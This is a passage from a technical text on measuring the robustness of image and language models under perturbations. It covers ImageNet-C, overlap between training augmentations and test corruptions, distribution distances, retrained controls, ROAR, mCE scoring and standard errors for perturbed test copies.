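The same problem arises without web data. Developers often alter training images at random, which is called data augmentation, so that the network learns to ignore such changes. The rules of ImageNet-C exclude its fifteen types of damage from training, but the alterations developers still use may look much like them. For example, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, describe overlaying several shifted copies of a photo, which looks rather like motion blur. Networks trained with such overlays did much better on motion-blurred photos than a network trained without them, while training with colour changes gave no benefit on those photos.

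To measure the resemblance, they describe a change t by f(t), the average shift that it causes in a network's features. They draw many random augmentations a and compute

distance = minimum over a of ‖f(a) − average of f(c)‖

where c stands for random draws of one type of test damage. They trained networks with 512 combinations of nine basic alterations. For 12 of the 15 types of damage, the distance had a rank correlation above 0.6 with the error rate, so the closer the nearest augmentation, the fewer errors the network tended to make. Brightness was an exception.

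Mintun and colleagues use the nearest augmentation rather than the average one because a network can learn to handle a perturbation from a small amount of exposure. When they trained networks on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, errors on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero. This seriously limits FID as a measure of mismatch. If one LAION image in a thousand were foggy, the model would have 400,000 foggy images, perhaps enough to learn from, yet removing them would hardly change the means and covariances that FID compares. A large FID shows that two collections differ overall, but the training data may still contain many examples of the perturbation.

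The group then built a second benchmark, ImageNet-C̄ (with a bar over the C). From 30 new types of damage they chose the ten least like ImageNet-C, and set the severities so that a network with ordinary training would find both benchmarks about equally hard. That removes the confusion between hard and new. The table gives accuracy for ResNet-50 networks with different augmentations:

| Augmentation | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C̄ | Gain over ordinary training |
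|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.9% | 42.3% | – |
| AutoAugment (learned mix of alterations) | 45.0% | 44.3% | 3.1, then 2.0 points |
| AugMix (overlaid simple alterations) | 50.8% | 47.6% | 8.9, then 5.3 points |
| Patch Gaussian (squares of noise) | 50.7% | 43.4% | 8.8, then 1.1 points |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian score equally well on ImageNet-C, but on unfamiliar corruptions AugMix keeps more than half of its advantage while Patch Gaussian loses nearly all of it. Five other robust models that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent drop, which supports the explanation that the ImageNet-C scores were inflated by the resemblance between the training augmentations and the test corruptions.

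### Checks with access to the training data

A tester who has the training data can search it, but a keyword search finds only images whose captions mention the perturbation, and captions rarely mention something like JPEG compression. Looking at a random sample is a better way to estimate how common the perturbation is, but it cannot rule out exposure. Even if 3,000 random images contain no fog, LAION-400M could still hold almost 400,000 foggy ones.

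To search all the training data, the tester can apply the perturbation to clean images, train a classifier to recognise the result, run it over the whole set and check some of the flagged images by eye. The classifier also needs testing on real examples, because one trained on artificial fog may miss real fog. The number of images flagged depends heavily on the threshold. Mayilvahanan and colleagues classified 7.9% of their deduplicated LAION images as renditions with a strict threshold and 13.9% with a looser one. A strict threshold gives a conservative minimum for the number of perturbed images, but a tester who wants to show that the perturbation is absent needs a loose one.

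For text, exact search is easy where developers publish the data. A tester can count how often common misspellings appear and compare this with the counts for the correct forms. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) used exact search to check whether language models had seen the test items. The task was to judge whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Even after software removed every noun, models that answered directly kept 36–72% of their above-chance accuracy on the MNLI benchmark, but only 14–29% on ANLI, a benchmark written to avoid easy clues.

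Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested whether memorisation explained high scores on perturbed MNLI items, which seemed likely because MNLI is old and widely copied. They searched the public training data of the language model OLMo 2 for 13-word strings from the items, and found source texts for 21% of MNLI items and for over 70% of items in the first two rounds of ANLI. Across 80 comparisons, items with a known source text were no more robust than the rest. They then built 368 new items, each a pair of texts, from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models that were not part of the test wrote the second text for 316 of the items, and volunteers checked the answers to all 368. When nouns were removed, all eight language models tested kept more accuracy on new items in MNLI's style than on items without its clues. This advantage reversed when function words, which carry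 those clues, were removed instead. A high score on perturbed inputs may therefore come from clues to the answer that the perturbation leaves in place, rather than from exposure or generalisation.

Searching the stored training data will usually miss augmentations, because the training software tends to create them as it runs. The tester needs the training code or a list of the augmentations and their strengths.

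### Checks without access

Most developers of leading models don't release their training data, so the tester has to ask what it contains. It helps to ask where the data came from, what the filters removed, which alterations the software added, and whether anyone used a robustness benchmark to select data. The answers may be incomplete. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), which compared 36 vision models, lists the lack of standard dataset documentation as a limitation.

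The size of a training set is a poor guide to what it contains. Zimmerli and colleagues measured how often alterations such as masks, colour changes and ImageNet-C damage turned right answers into wrong ones. Models trained on ten times more images had a failure rate 3.2 points lower. However, larger models tend to have more training data, and once the group separated the two factors, ten times more data was associated with a drop of only 0.46 points, compared with 12.53 for a tenfold increase in model size. A version of DINOv2 had the lowest failure rate, 10.3%, although DINOv2 was trained on 142 million images, far fewer than many of its rivals.

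Zimmerli and colleagues credit the careful selection of DINOv2's data. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (2025) describes that selection more critically: the developers used benchmark images to search for similar training images, and added the benchmarks' own training images, with up to 100 repeats. This brings the training data closer to the benchmark in subject, which could inflate the model's score even if the training images aren't damaged in the same way.

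If the developer cooperates but will not share data, both sides can agree on held-out perturbations, which the developer promises to keep out of training. These should look different from the training alterations, not just have different names. Mintun and colleagues consider the four extra types that come with ImageNet-C too similar to the main fifteen for this purpose. It also matters how the perturbations differ. When Zimmerli and colleagues trained networks on photos covered with coloured geometric masks, the networks handled new mask shapes but not new colours, so a test that varied only the shapes would have overstated how well they generalised.

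If the developer does not say whether the training data contained a perturbation, the remaining option is to invent one, as Li and colleagues did for LAION-C. The new perturbation should leave the right answer unchanged, and it is most informative when compared with a familiar one that people find equally hard. A much lower score on the invented perturbation suggests that exposure helped with the familiar one. The invented one may simply be harder for the model, though, so it is better to test several. Invented perturbations also lose their value once they are public. Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on LAION-C, but it has been available to download since 2025, so a tester cannot assume that a 2026 model was not trained on it. To avoid this doubt, a tester can write a few new distortions and keep the images private until after the test.

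## Telling whether the mismatch is small or large

A mismatch may be too small to matter even if the training data contained no examples of the perturbation. "Small" can mean that people hardly notice the change, that it moves each input only a short distance, that p and q are nearly the same distribution, or that the model loses little accuracy. A mismatch can be small in one of these senses and large in another, so a tester who reports a small mismatch should state which sense they mean.

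The light JPEG compression in ImageNet-C's files is almost invisible, yet it cut a noise-trained network's accuracy from 57% to 10%. An obvious change can also do little harm. Ford and colleagues tested networks on CIFAR-10-C, whose strongest contrast setting makes the small pictures look washed out. A network trained on clean pictures still got 85.7% of them right, while one trained with mild Gaussian noise got 19.4%. The change was the same for both networks, so its effect depended on how each had been trained.

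Distance is easy to compute but hard to interpret. The usual choice is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. If noise with standard deviation σ is added to an image with n values, the image typically moves by

σ√n

A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so noise with σ = 0.1 (on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1) moves it a distance of about 5.54. The same noise moves a 224 × 224 ImageNet photo, which has more pixels, about 39, so a distance means little without the image size.

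Distance also ignores direction. Rajput (2026), in *The Matching Principle*, gives an approximation for how far a small change Δ moves a network's internal representation φ(x), the list of numbers from which the network computes its answer:

average of ‖φ(x + Δ) − φ(x)‖² ≈ average of Tr(J(x)ᵀJ(x)Σ)

Here J(x) is the rate at which each number in the representation changes with each input value, and Σ, the average of ΔΔᵀ, describes the size and direction of the input changes. Suppose a network takes two inputs, u and v, and computes 10u + 0.1v. A change of 0.1 in u moves the result by 1, while the same change in v moves it by only 0.01, so the network is a hundred times more sensitive to u than to v. The approximation holds only for small changes, so it is unreliable for large ones such as heavy fog.

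### Total variation distance

The total variation distance measures the difference between two distributions directly:

TV(p, q) = maximum over sets S of |p(S) − q(S)|

where p(S) is the probability that a draw from p falls in the set S. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

It limits how much accuracy can change. Let E be the error set, with each input paired with its label. The error rate is then p(E) on clean inputs and q(E) on perturbed ones. Since E is one of the sets S in the definition,

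|clean accuracy − average-case accuracy| = |p(E) − q(E)| ≤ TV(p, q)

This holds for every model, however its developers trained it.

The bound is useful when a perturbation changes few inputs. If it adds typos to only 3% of messages, the probability of any set of messages changes by at most 0.03, so accuracy changes by at most 3 points, however bad the typos are. A measured drop in accuracy also gives a minimum for the total variation distance. ResNet-50's accuracy was 36.9 points lower on ImageNet-C than on clean photos, so the distance between the two is at least 0.369.

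It usually fails when the perturbation affects every input. For example, an 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Continuous Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of a thousandth of one step would be invisible and would hardly ever change a network's answer. Let S be the set of images in which every value is a whole number. Every clean image is in S, so p(S) = 1. The probability that continuous noise leaves every value exactly whole is 0, so q(S) = 0. The distance is therefore 1, and the bound allows accuracy to change by up to 100 percentage points.

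If the software then rounds the values back to whole numbers, this noise disappears, because a value would have to move by 500 standard deviations to round differently. The distance falls from 1 to 0, although the images look the same before and after rounding. Stronger noise remains after rounding, and the distance probably stays close to 1, because each of thousands of pixels gives a little evidence of noise.

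The distance is also hard to measure. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, note that finite samples cannot give an accurate estimate of it for arbitrary distributions. For example, two collections of 10,000 photos from the same distribution will normally have no photo in common, so a set S that contains exactly the photos in one collection separates the two perfectly, even though the true distance is zero.

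### Counting only the differences that classifiers can detect

Total variation is too strict because S can be any set at all, including "images with whole-number values", which is unlike the error set of any ordinary classifier. Ben-David and colleagues therefore count only the sets that a given class of classifiers, H, can pick out. They consider classifiers with two possible answers, 0 and 1, and define

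d_H(p, q) = 2 × maximum over h in H of |p(h = 1) − q(h = 1)|

where p(h = 1) is the probability that classifier h answers 1 on a draw from p. The factor of 2 is a convention, so the result lies between 0 and 2.

To estimate this quantity, a tester can train a classifier from H to tell clean inputs from perturbed ones. If the best such classifier mistakes a share a of the clean inputs for perturbed ones and a share b of the perturbed inputs for clean ones, then

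d_H ≈ 2(1 − a − b)

With a = 10% and b = 20%, the estimate is 1.4. A classifier that only guesses has a + b = 1, so the estimate is 0.

The bound on accuracy uses a slightly different version, d, in which the sets are the inputs on which two classifiers in H disagree. Let h* be the classifier in H with the lowest total of its error rates on p and q, and call that total λ. Then every classifier h in H satisfies

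error of h on q ≤ error of h on p + ½d + λ

The proof has three steps:

1. On q, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. The error of h on q is therefore at most the error of h* on q plus the rate of disagreement on q.
2. By the definition of d, the rate of disagreement on q is at most ½d higher than the rate on p.
3. On p, the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so the rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their errors on p.

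Adding these up gives the bound, with the two errors of h* combined into λ.

A classifier that does well on clean inputs will also do well on perturbed inputs if classifiers like it can hardly tell clean inputs from perturbed ones and a single classifier could do well on both. The second condition matters because blur can destroy the information that any classifier would need. In that case λ is large, and better training cannot fix the problem.

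For modern networks the guarantee is mostly out of reach. An estimate from m inputs of each kind needs a safety margin of

4√((2V · ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m)

where V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class H is, and δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. Linear classifiers on CIFAR-10's 3,072 values have V = 3,073. With 50,000 pictures of each kind and δ = 5%, the margin is about 4.8, although an error rate can never exceed 1. Neural networks are usually far more flexible, which makes the margin larger still. A flexible network could also learn to detect noise too weak to affect accuracy, and d would then be close to its maximum.

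The classifier that separates clean from perturbed inputs is still useful as a rough check. If a well-trained network can't tell them apart on photos it hasn't seen, the mismatch is probably harmless to similar networks. If it can, the tester knows that the inputs differ but not whether the difference does any harm. The same is true of FID, which compares averages and covariances of image features.

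### How far the inputs would have to move

Transport distance takes account of the size of a change, so invisible noise counts for almost nothing. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift*, give the standard definition. A transport plan γ(s, t) specifies how much probability to move from each point s of one distribution to each point t of the other, and c(s, t) is the cost of the move. The best plan has the lowest total cost:

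minimum over γ of ∬ c(s, t) γ(s, t) ds dt

The cost is often the squared Euclidean distance. One possible plan moves every clean image to its own perturbed version, so the average squared size of the perturbation is an upper limit on the minimum total cost. For a CIFAR-10 picture, the square root of that limit is about 0.0002 for the noise of a thousandth of a step and 5.54 for noise with σ = 0.1, while total variation is 1 in both cases.

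The best transport plan may move inputs much less, on average, than the perturbation does. Suppose every photo is as common in p as its mirror image, and the tester flips every photo. Each photo moves a long way, but the distribution stays the same, so the transport distance is 0. Jiang and colleagues prove that a perturbation of inputs and labels can always turn one distribution into another, and that the best transport plan gives the perturbation with the smallest average size.

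Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, instead fix a level of risk, such as a 30% error rate, and compute the smallest change to the data that would bring the model to it. Suppose a model gets nine of ten photos right, and the two of those nine that need to move least to be misclassified must move squared distances of 0.04 and 0.09. Moving these two raises the error rate from 10% to 30%, and the average squared distance moved over all ten photos is (0.04 + 0.09)/10 = 0.013. A model with a higher average is more stable by this measure. Because the calculation uses the most harmful change, it is closer to an adversarial test than to an average over random perturbations.

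Their measure can also penalize changes in how common each input is. A car-park classifier may do worse in winter because the camera takes more pictures in the dark, even if each dark picture looks like the dark pictures in the training data. Blanchet and colleagues call this a sub-population shift and distinguish it from data corruption, which changes the inputs themselves. Two weights set how heavily the measure penalizes each kind of change, and setting a weight to infinity rules out that kind.

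A small transport distance does not guarantee a small loss of accuracy, because a tiny change to a photo near the boundary between two answers can change the model's answer. The distance also depends on the cost function. Shifting a detailed photo sideways by one pixel can move it a large Euclidean distance, although a person would hardly notice the shift.

### The retrained control

None of these distances shows how much accuracy the mismatch costs a particular model. For that, the tester can train a second model on perturbed data and compare three numbers:

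- A: the accuracy of the clean-trained model on clean inputs
- B: the accuracy of the clean-trained model on perturbed inputs
- C: the accuracy on perturbed inputs of a model of the same design, trained on inputs with the same perturbation

The total loss then splits into two parts:

A − B = (A − C) + (C − B)

A and C are both scores for models tested on the kind of data they were trained on, clean for A and perturbed for C, so A − C estimates how much harder the perturbation makes the task. B and C come from the same perturbed test and differ only in that B's model was trained on clean data, so C − B estimates how much the mismatch lowers the score.

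With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.15 on CIFAR-10, Ford and colleagues report A = 95% and C = 77.5%, so the harder task accounts for 17.5 points. They show B only as a curve, so the loss from the mismatch is 77.5% minus the value read from the graph. For InceptionV3 on ImageNet, they give all three numbers. The network got 75.9% of clean photos right and averaged 40.3% across five severities of Gaussian noise, while the version trained with noise averaged 67.5%. Of the 35.6 points lost, 8.4 come from the harder task and 27.2 from the mismatch.

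A recent experiment gives an even more lopsided split. Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with different shares of perturbed pictures, ten times for each share. In one test they turned a fifth of the pixels black or white, which is known as salt-and-pepper noise. The clean-trained network got about 25% of these pictures right, but with noise in only 10–20% of the training pictures accuracy rose to about 91%. The table adds the speech recognisers from the Aurora 2 task:

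| Test | A | B | C | Harder task (A − C) | Mismatch (C − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, salt-and-pepper noise | 93% | 25% | 91% | 2 points | 66 points |
| CIFAR-10, strong blur | 93% | 20% | over 80% | under 13 points | over 60 points |
| ImageNet, Gaussian noise | 75.9% | 40.3% | 67.5% | 8.4 points | 27.2 points |
| Spoken digits, noise as loud as the voice | 99.6% | 15.4% | 66.4% | 33.2 points | 51.0 points |

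The split helps to decide how to reduce the loss. Salt-and-pepper noise destroys almost none of the information that the network needs, so different training can recover nearly all of the lost accuracy. In the speech test, training with noise recovered 51 points but left a loss of 33 points. A better microphone might help that recogniser more than further training.

The control must be trained on exactly the same perturbation that the model under test receives, including any changes from saving the files. The noise-trained InceptionV3 was no longer a proper control on ImageNet-C's compressed files, because it had not trained on noisy pictures that were then compressed. It was only 3.7 points ahead of the clean-trained InceptionV3 on those files, so a tester who used these scores would wrongly attribute about nine-tenths of the loss to the harder task.

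C is also not the best accuracy that anyone could reach. Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 control got 99.9% of its noisy training pictures right but only 77.5% of the noisy test pictures. It had enough capacity to fit the training data and failed to generalise to new pictures, so more photos or a better training method might raise C. If C rose to 85%, the share of the loss due to the harder task would fall from 17.5 to 10 points, and the share due to the mismatch would grow by 7.5. For a given clean-trained model, C − B is therefore better read as a minimum for what different training could gain. The gap between training and test accuracy also grew with the noise:

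| Noise on CIFAR-10 (σ) | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 100% | 94.8% |
| 0.075 | 100% | 90.4% |
| 0.15 | 99.9% | 77.5% |
| 0.25 | 99.4% | 62.2% |

If C is low but people still recognise most of the perturbed pictures, the pictures contain enough information and the control has failed to use it. Random differences between training runs may explain a C − B of only a few points, so a tester should train the control more than once.

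Retraining a very large model from scratch may take too much compute. Fine-tuning, or continuing to train the existing model on perturbed data, takes less, but it changes what C means because the fine-tuned model has learned from both clean and perturbed inputs. Fine-tuning can still show that some of the loss is recoverable.

### Deleted pixels and the ROAR dispute

Researchers who test explanations of neural networks face the same problem. A feature attribution method scores each pixel by how much it contributed to the network's answer. One way to test the method is to delete the highest-scoring pixels and measure how far accuracy falls. Accuracy may fall a lot because the method found the important pixels, or because a photo with pixels deleted is unlike anything in the training data.

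Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the effect of the mismatch by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photos with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on clean photos fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photos with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. Of the 76.2 points lost, about 13 therefore came from the missing information and about 63 from the mismatch.

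ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", is a test of attribution methods. It uses each method to score the pixels of every training and test photo, replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, and trains five new networks from scratch at each level. The better the method, the further the retrained networks' accuracy should fall. Several popular methods did no better than choosing pixels at random, while two that combine many noisy estimates, VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, did much better.

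A small artificial example from Hooker and colleagues shows why the retraining matters. Only four of the 16 features in their data carried information about the label, and they removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the useless ones. A linear model that wasn't retrained soon lost accuracy, which made the useless features look important. When the model was retrained, its accuracy didn't fall until they started removing the informative features.

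The main objection to ROAR, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that the retrained network is not the network whose answers are being explained. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, argue that this can make a correct explanation look bad. Suppose a network recognises dogs by their faces, and an attribution method correctly marks the faces. After the faces are deleted, a new network can learn to recognise dogs by their tails. Its accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the method a poor score. Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-scoring pixels instead of deleting them, and retraining only the last layer of the original network. This stays closer to the network under study and, with a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, is 100 times faster than full retraining.

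The objection matters less in a perturbation test, where the tester wants to know what accuracy is possible on the perturbed inputs. A control that recognises blurred dogs by their outlines fairly measures that accuracy, even if the clean-trained model relied on fur. But C − B doesn't show why the clean-trained model failed, because the two models may use different features.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, point out another weakness of ROAR that affects perturbation tests directly, which is that the shape of the deleted area can reveal the answer. If the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a photo, a good attribution method marks the object, and the hole left by deleting it shows where it was. The retrained network can then score highly even though the object has been deleted. Their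 alternative, ROAD, fills the holes with values that make the deleted area hard to recognise, and requires no retraining.

Hooker and colleagues' random deletion avoids this leak because the pattern of holes doesn't depend on the label. The perturbation in a test shouldn't depend on the label either. If most boats in a test are in fog and most cars are not, a control trained on such photos can learn to predict "boat" from the fog, and C will be too high. A tester who adds the perturbation with software can prevent this by drawing its type and severity independently of the label.

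The arrangement of the damage also matters, even when the amount is the same. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, trained networks on photos of 200 bird species with 90% of the area deleted. Accuracy was 62.0% when the deleted pixels were scattered at random, but 5.3% when they formed a single rectangle. After scattered deletion, the remaining pixels still show the outline of the whole bird, while a large rectangle can hide it completely. Each network was tested on the same kind of damage it was trained on, so most of the difference must come from lost information.

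This is a problem for ROAR because a method can improve its score just by marking more compact areas. Song and colleagues smoothed the attribution scores with a Gaussian blur, which cannot add information about the network, and the ROAR result improved in 76 of 81 comparisons. ROAD has the same problem, as the same smoothing improved its result in 78 of 81. As an alternative, *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) regenerates the input instead of retraining the model, and compares the result with random deletions of the same number of items.

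## Measuring average performance under perturbation

The accuracies A, B and C in a retrained control are averages, and so are most published robustness scores. To get one, a tester has to combine answers to different items, under different perturbations and at different severities. Two testers with the same answers can combine them differently and report different numbers, so it helps to fix the procedure in advance:

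1. Fix the model, including its version, input processing and any random settings, and score it on the clean items.
2. Draw perturbations for each item from the perturbation distribution and save the altered copies. Give every model in the comparison the same copies.
3. Record each answer as 1 (right) or 0 (wrong), along with its item, perturbation type, severity and copy number.
4. Average over the copies of each item, then over items, severities and types, using the weights chosen beforehand.
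5. Work out the uncertainty from the differences between items.
6. Report the average with its uncertainty, the clean accuracy, the numbers of items and copies, and a table by type and severity.

Averaging first over each item's copies and then across items matters if some items have more copies than others. If the software makes ten copies of each long question and two of each short one, a single average over all answers counts each long question five times as heavily as each short one.

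### Corruption error, relative error and flips

Hendrycks and Dietterich score networks on ImageNet-C by their errors. Let E(f, c, s) be the share of photos that network f gets wrong under damage type c at severity s. The corruption error compares f with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, c, s) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, c, s)

The mean corruption error, mCE, is the average of CE over the fifteen corruption types, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better.

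Dividing by AlexNet's error adjusts for the difficulty of each corruption. Averaged over severities, AlexNet misclassified 92.3% of photos under impulse noise but only 56.5% under changed brightness. An extra percentage point of error under brightness therefore raises the mCE about 1.6 times as much as one under impulse noise. Summing the errors across severities before dividing also prevents a mild setting, where AlexNet rarely errs, from producing a huge ratio.

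The mCE rewards any reduction in errors on damaged photos, even if the network has only become better at photos in general. Relative corruption error counts just the errors that the damage adds:

relative CE(f, c) = Σₛ [E(f, c, s) − E_clean(f)] / Σₛ [E(AlexNet, c, s) − E_clean(AlexNet)]

The relative mCE is the average of the relative errors over all types of damage. A model that loses little accuracy under damage gets a low relative mCE, even if it was poor to begin with. A classifier that answers "dog" to everything has a relative mCE of 0, although its mCE is about 129. The measure is also unstable when the damage barely affects the reference. If the reference loses 0.3 points under some type of damage and another model loses 0.9, that model's relative error is 300, though neither loss matters much.

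Flip probability measures prediction stability on sequences of gradually changing photos. For m sequences of n frames,

FP(f) = 1/(m(n − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[f(xᵢ,ⱼ) ≠ f(xᵢ,ⱼ₋₁)]

where i runs over sequences, j runs from 2 to n, and the bracket counts 1 if two neighbouring frames get different answers. Noisy frames don't develop from one another, so for noise Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each frame with the clean photo.

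Comparing only consecutive frames favours models whose predictions rarely change, but it can miss a lasting change. If a model labels the first five of 31 frames "dog" and the rest "cat", only one of the 30 consecutive pairs differs, so its flip probability is 1/30, even though 26 of the 30 later predictions differ from the first. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025), a study of image-text models in specialised fields, uses a label flip probability as well as accuracy.

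### From AlexNet to ResNet-50, and since

Whether a newer model looks more robust can depend on the measure used. The table compares two historical networks by their average error and the share of accuracy they keep, both calculated from Hendrycks and Dietterich's results for each type of perturbation.

| | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 43.5% | 23.9% |
| Average error on ImageNet-C | 79% | 61% |
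| mCE | 100 | 76.7 |
| Relative mCE | 100 | 105.0 |
| Share of clean accuracy kept under damage | 37% | 51% |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, clean error fell by almost half, but mCE fell by less than a quarter. In percentage points, error fell by about 20 on clean photos and 18 on damaged ones. The damage therefore added slightly more errors for ResNet-50 than for AlexNet, which is why the relative mCE rose to 105. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness in itself had barely changed.

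The last row of the table suggests otherwise. It uses a score that divides perturbed accuracy by clean accuracy, from *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021). AlexNet had lower clean accuracy, so a loss of 35 points took away a larger share of it. Both calculations are correct, and readers can do either if the tester reports both clean and perturbed accuracy.

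Unlike earlier models, recent ones have improved more on corrupted images than on clean ones. *DINOv3* (2025) reports a clean accuracy of 88.4% and an mCE of 19.6 for the model of the same name. That is half the clean error of ResNet-50 and about a quarter of its mCE. Clean accuracy also predicts robustness less well than it did. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that networks with similar clean error had fairly similar corruption errors. In DINOv3's comparison, EVA-CLIP has a clean accuracy of 87.9%, only half a point lower than DINOv3's, but an mCE of 33.0. Exposure to damaged images in training may explain some of the improvement.

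### What the average hides

A model's average performance can improve while it gets worse at what its users need. *PushPull-Net* (Bennabhaktula, Alegre and colleagues, 2024) changed the first layer of ResNet-18 so that it subtracts the response of an opposite filter. The modified network's error, averaged over the fifteen types of damage in ImageNet-C, was 5.1% lower than the ordinary network's. Its error was 33% lower on pixelated photos, and without pixelation the average improvement would have been only 3.1%. Its error was 8% higher under changed brightness and 9% higher in fog, so the ordinary network would be a better choice for a foggy car park.

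Averaging over many harmless settings can also bury a serious failure. Saxena and colleagues tested three Qwen3-VL models, which answer questions about images, under 133 combinations of alteration and severity. On MMBench, a set of such questions, the average loss was about 2 points. The table shows the loss for some of the alterations, in percentage points:

| Alteration | Low severity | Medium | High |
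|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarging (upsampling) | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.8 | 6.0 | 25.3 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A developer who saw only the 2-point figure would not know to check how the product enlarges images. Averaging over severities would also hide the odd result for glass blur, which did the most harm at its lowest setting. Every reported average should come with a table like this one. If there are too many perturbation types for a full table, the tester can print the largest losses and publish the complete results as a file.

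Equal weights are still a choice of weights, because similar types of damage can take over the average. Laugros and colleagues trained one network on each type of damage in ImageNet-C and measured how much this helped with the other types. Training on one kind of noise helped with other kinds, and noise, blur and pixelation overlapped considerably. These make up eight of the fifteen types, so the mCE mostly rewards progress on them:

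| Training | Average CE, noise, blur and pixelation | Average CE, other seven types |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81 | 73 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 |
| ANT (noise chosen to be hard for the network) | 60 | 68 |

Averaged over all fifteen perturbation types, ANT is ahead of AugMix, about 64 to 66. If noise, blur and pixelation had less than a third of the weight, AugMix would be ahead. A tester who does not know how common each type is in use should check whether the ranking stays the same under other reasonable weights.

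### The choice of reference model

*Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) points out that dividing by a shared reference rescales each damage type's contribution to the average and leaves the order of models on that type unchanged. The division can still change the order of the models' averages, so Hendrycks and Dietterich's statement that any reference model will do in place of AlexNet is true only within one type of damage.

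Suppose model X gets 40% of noisy photos and 20% of brightened photos wrong, and model Y gets 30% and 28% wrong. If the reference model gets 80% and 40% wrong, X scores 50 and Y scores 54, so X looks better. If the reference model instead gets 40% of both wrong, X scores 75 and Y scores 72.5, so Y looks better.

*One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (Nematallah, 2026) describes the same problem in comparisons of computer speed. The geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product, avoids it. Dividing by a reference changes every model's geometric mean by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. *fev-bench* (2025), a forecasting benchmark, uses the geometric mean for this reason. In our example, the geometric mean puts X first whatever the reference, since √(40 × 20) = 28.3 is lower than √(30 × 28) = 29.0. Yet if users meet noise and brightness equally often, X will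 fail on 30% of their photos and Y on 29%. To forecast failures, the tester needs the ordinary weighted average of the error rates, with no reference model.

Published scores are also hard to compare because papers use different reference models. Saxena and colleagues use one for MMBench and another for their second set of questions. *uTHCD-C* (2026), a test on handwritten Tamil characters, divides by the errors of a VGG16 network, so its best score of 0.75 can't be compared with ResNet-50's 76.7. Bennabhaktula and colleagues report an "mCE" of 49.95% for their best ResNet-50, but this is the plain average error, so it should be compared with the ordinary ResNet-50's 61%, not its 76.7.

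### Sampling error with perturbed copies

Another set of test items would have given a slightly different average. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger collection. If the accuracy is a and the n answers are independent, the standard error is

SE = √(a(1 − a)/n)

and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side of the measured accuracy.

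Perturbed copies of one item are not independent, because a model that fails on one noisy version of a difficult photo will probably fail on others. Take 1,000 items with ten copies each and an accuracy of 80%. If all 10,000 answers were independent, the standard error would be 0.4 points. If the ten copies always agreed, nine of them would add no information, and the standard error would be about 1.3 points. For n items with k copies each, the general formula is

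SE = √( a(1 − a)/(nk) · (1 + (k − 1)r) )

where r is the correlation between the scores of two copies of the same item. With r = 0.5, the standard error is 0.94 points. Going from ten copies to a hundred lowers it only to 0.90, while 10,000 different items with one copy each would bring it down to 0.4. If the tester can afford more runs, new items are usually worth more than new copies.

Errors of this size occur in real tests. Miller examined DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, and found a standard error of 1.34 points after accounting for the grouping of questions by passage, compared with 0.44 without accounting for it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model tests are 40–60% too small.

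The remedy is simple when every item has the same number of copies. The tester averages the copies of each item into one score, then divides the standard deviation of those scores by √n. For a more complicated measure such as mCE, the tester can resample:

1. Draw n items at random from the test, with replacement, so that some items appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the copies of every item drawn.
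3. Recompute the measure, for the reference model as well.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling single copies would treat them as independent again. *A Calibrated Instrument* resamples whole questions for this reason.

LAION-C's 131,040 images are perturbed copies of only 4,368 photos, so its effective sample size may be much smaller than its image count. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 0.14 points if results on all the images are independent, and 0.76 points if a model always gets either all or none of a photo's copies right. Li and colleagues chose the dataset's size so that a 3-point difference between models would be statistically significant. For the overall average, it would be significant even with the larger standard error.

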